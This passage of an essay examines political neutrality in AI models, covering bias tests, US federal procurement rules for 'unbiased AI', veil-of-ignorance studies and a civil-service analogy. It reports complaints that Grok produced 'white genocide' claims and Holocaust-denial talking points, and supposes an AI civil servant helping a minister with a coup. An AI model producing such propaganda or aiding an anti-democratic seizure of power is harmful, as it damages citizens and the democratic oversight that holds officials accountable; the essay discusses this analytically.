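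This division won't settle every case, because experts may disagree about the studies, and someone has to decide when a disagreement is serious enough to report. Accuracy also can't replace balance. As Stray points out, a writer can mislead people using only true statements, by leaving out important facts or picking unusual examples. A chatbot that described three deaths at village clinics and none in the capital might describe each one accurately and still give a false impression.

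Stray expects that maximum equal approval will usually favor accurate answers, because a camp would reject an answer that left out its best evidence. This reasoning only covers evidence that at least one camp wants included. If the village clinic's only surgeon is about to retire, both camps might approve of an answer that omits this, because the retirement undermines both the case for keeping the clinic and the case for moving its surgeon to the capital. A good test would therefore need a check on the facts that doesn't depend on either camp.

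### Questions that nobody asked

A balanced answer can still influence politics by shaping what people argue about. For *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. The issues these voters considered most important closely matched the ones the news media covered most. The study could not prove that the coverage caused the voters' priorities, but later experiments found that changing the mix of news stories can change which problems people consider serious.

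A chatbot can have the same kind of influence. Suppose the ministry's chatbot always gives a fair account of whether to close the village clinic or take a surgeon from the capital, but never mentions that a small tax increase would pay to keep both. It would pass a test that compares how it treats the two camps, because it leaves out the tax option for both.

The companies' tests have a similar blind spot, because they start with questions somebody has already chosen. OpenAI drew its topics from the platforms of the major American parties and from prominent cultural disputes. This is a reasonable way to find questions the parties disagree on, but it will miss issues that both prefer to avoid.

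Testers could use open questions to find habits that paired prompts miss. They might ask a model a hundred times what a country should do about long hospital waits, then count which options it raises and which it puts first. They could also vary where the user lives and see whether the list changes. But to call the model's habits biased, testers would need a view about which options deserve mention, and nobody has a complete and neutral list.

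### The American procurement rule

The United States government has written neutrality into its contracts for AI. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. That December, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to carry it out. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), also known as memorandum M-26-04, sets out two principles for the language models that agencies buy:

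- **Truth-seeking:** models must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality:** models must be nonpartisan tools, and developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into their outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

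Because of the word "intentionally", the second principle mainly requires neutrality of aim. A developer who secretly instructed a model to praise a party would breach it, but one whose model leaned left after training only on facts would not clearly do so. The exception for judgments that users can see resembles Fisher and colleagues' transparency. The memorandum does not specify which principle should prevail if they conflict.

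The order's title is partisan, since "woke" is mostly a conservative term for criticizing the left. But as in Patten's example of Denmark and Norway, a partisan motive doesn't have to make the standard partisan. Whether the standard is neutral depends on whether officials apply it the same way to models that lean left or right.

Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies. They must obtain from the seller at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, and a way for users to report violations. They may also ask for details such as the model's standing instructions and the results of bias tests. OMB gives paired political prompts as an example of such a test. An agency can end a contract if the seller refuses to correct a violation. The memorandum expires two years after its date unless OMB extends it.

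Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, supports the goals but doubts the enforcement. Companies can test their own models, and users' complaints go to the seller, which has an interest in ignoring them. Agencies have to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", though most major developers already had contracts. Her main example is Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI. A coalition that included Hickok's organization complained to OMB that Grok had produced claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and talking points used by Holocaust deniers. As of March 2026, she wrote, the government was still expanding its use of Grok, including on a Defense Department platform open to more than 3 million people.

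Hickok is a party to that complaint, but her point about self-testing holds regardless of one's view of Grok. A company that designs the test, runs it and grades it with its own model has many chances to bias the results in its own favor without lying. Anthropic has published its prompts and method, so outsiders can at least repeat the work.

In August 2026, companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to parts of a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government. One of their concerns was the clause's "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The GSA adopted some of the public comments and issued its rules for new contracts on October 1 (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The rules were due to take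 effect on October 19 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). OMB had exempted national security systems but encouraged agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. The Pentagon has now sent its own guidance on the two principles to the officials in charge of its purchasing (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

### Choosing principles behind a veil

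A rule from one administration may not last beyond it, and the other party has little reason to regard it as neutral. Gabriel suggests looking for principles that people can accept despite their moral differences, without first settling which morality is true. One option is to find values that many moral traditions already share, perhaps including human rights. Another is to combine people's views by voting or a similar method, which brings the difficulties that voting theory has found. A third is to use Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, behind which people choose principles without knowing their position in society.

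Laura Weidinger and colleagues (2023) tested the third option in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*. In five studies, 2,508 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help a group whose members started from unequal positions. In one version, the group harvested trees, and some players had much better fields than others. The assistant could either maximize the total harvest, which meant helping those who were already doing well, or prioritize the worst-off player.

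Participants who didn't know their own position chose to help the worst-off more often than participants who did, and mentioned fairness more often when they explained their choice. Neither political views nor attitudes to risk adequately explained the difference. When the researchers later revealed the positions and let people choose again, those who had first chosen without knowing their position were more likely to keep their choice, even when changing it would have benefited them.

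A ministry choosing an objective for a public system, such as one that manages hospital waiting lists, could ask citizens to rank possible principles before they know whether they will need a new hip or a cancer operation. Their rankings would probably be less self-interested than answers to an ordinary survey, and perhaps more stable.

But the veil does not determine which principle people should choose. Take two of the three policies compared earlier, one that gives three groups 12, 9 and 1 points of well-being and one that gives each group 5. A person equally likely to belong to any group would expect an average of 7.3 points from the first policy and 5 from the second. Harsanyi argued that a rational person behind a veil would therefore choose the first. Rawls thought that people should guard against the worst outcome, which favors the second. Weidinger and colleagues found that real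 people moved toward Rawls's answer, but the participants could choose between only two principles, both written by the researchers.

The veil is also better at removing self-interest than at removing disagreement about values. A villager who doesn't know where she will live has no selfish reason to favor the mountains, but she may still believe that a country ought to preserve its villages. To keep that belief out of her choice, the experimenters would have to ask her to set aside her convictions, and she might reasonably refuse to be bound by the result.

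### The civil servant

Many countries employ officials who are supposed to be politically neutral and who leave the choice of objectives to others. In 1854, Stafford Northcote and Charles Trevelyan recommended that Britain select its officials by examination instead of patronage, and their report gradually led to a permanent civil service. British civil servants must serve the government of the day, whatever its politics, and keep the confidence of those who may form a future government. They give ministers honest advice, including unwelcome facts, and then carry out any lawful decision.

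This neutrality is between parties over time. A civil servant may close village clinics for one minister and reopen them for the next, so the effects of her work at any given moment can be thoroughly partisan. People accept this because the minister answers for the decision. The sociologist Max Weber said in a 1919 lecture that an official's honor lies in conscientiously carrying out even an order he thinks wrong, while a politician's lies in taking personal responsibility for what he does. In 1954, the British agriculture minister Thomas Dugdale resigned after an inquiry criticized his officials' handling of some farmland at Crichel Down. Few ministers have followed his example, but parliament can at least demand an explanation from them.

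An AI system could plausibly meet a similar standard. It would take its objective from an elected minister, work equally well for ministers of any party, report inconvenient results, and accept being replaced. Testers could give it the health programs of two rival parties and compare the quality of the plans it produced. This would extend Anthropic's paired prompts from essays to administration. The minister would then set the weight μ on keeping villages populated, and the system would be neutral in that it had no preferred value for μ.

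A minister who wants to cancel an election needs thousands of people to cooperate, and some of them will refuse. An AI civil servant that served every minister equally well would remove that obstacle, and it would pass a paired test as long as it gave both parties equal help with a coup. Anthropic's audit therefore includes a separate measure of whether a model helps to undermine liberal democracy, based on a test by Andrew Hall, one of the researchers who studied perceived slant. A government that wants an AI civil servant has to decide which orders the system should refuse, and in doing so the government takes a side against anyone who wants to give those orders.

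The other requirement is that the minister is really accountable. OMB says that agencies that follow its directives will ensure that humans are accountable for decisions involving language models. This is realistic when an official reads a summary and then decides. It is much less realistic when a system schedules 10,000 operations a day, because no minister could review them all, and one who approved them unread would be accountable in name only. Real control would then have to come from the votes, audits and appeals that distinguished the two countries with identical hospital systems.
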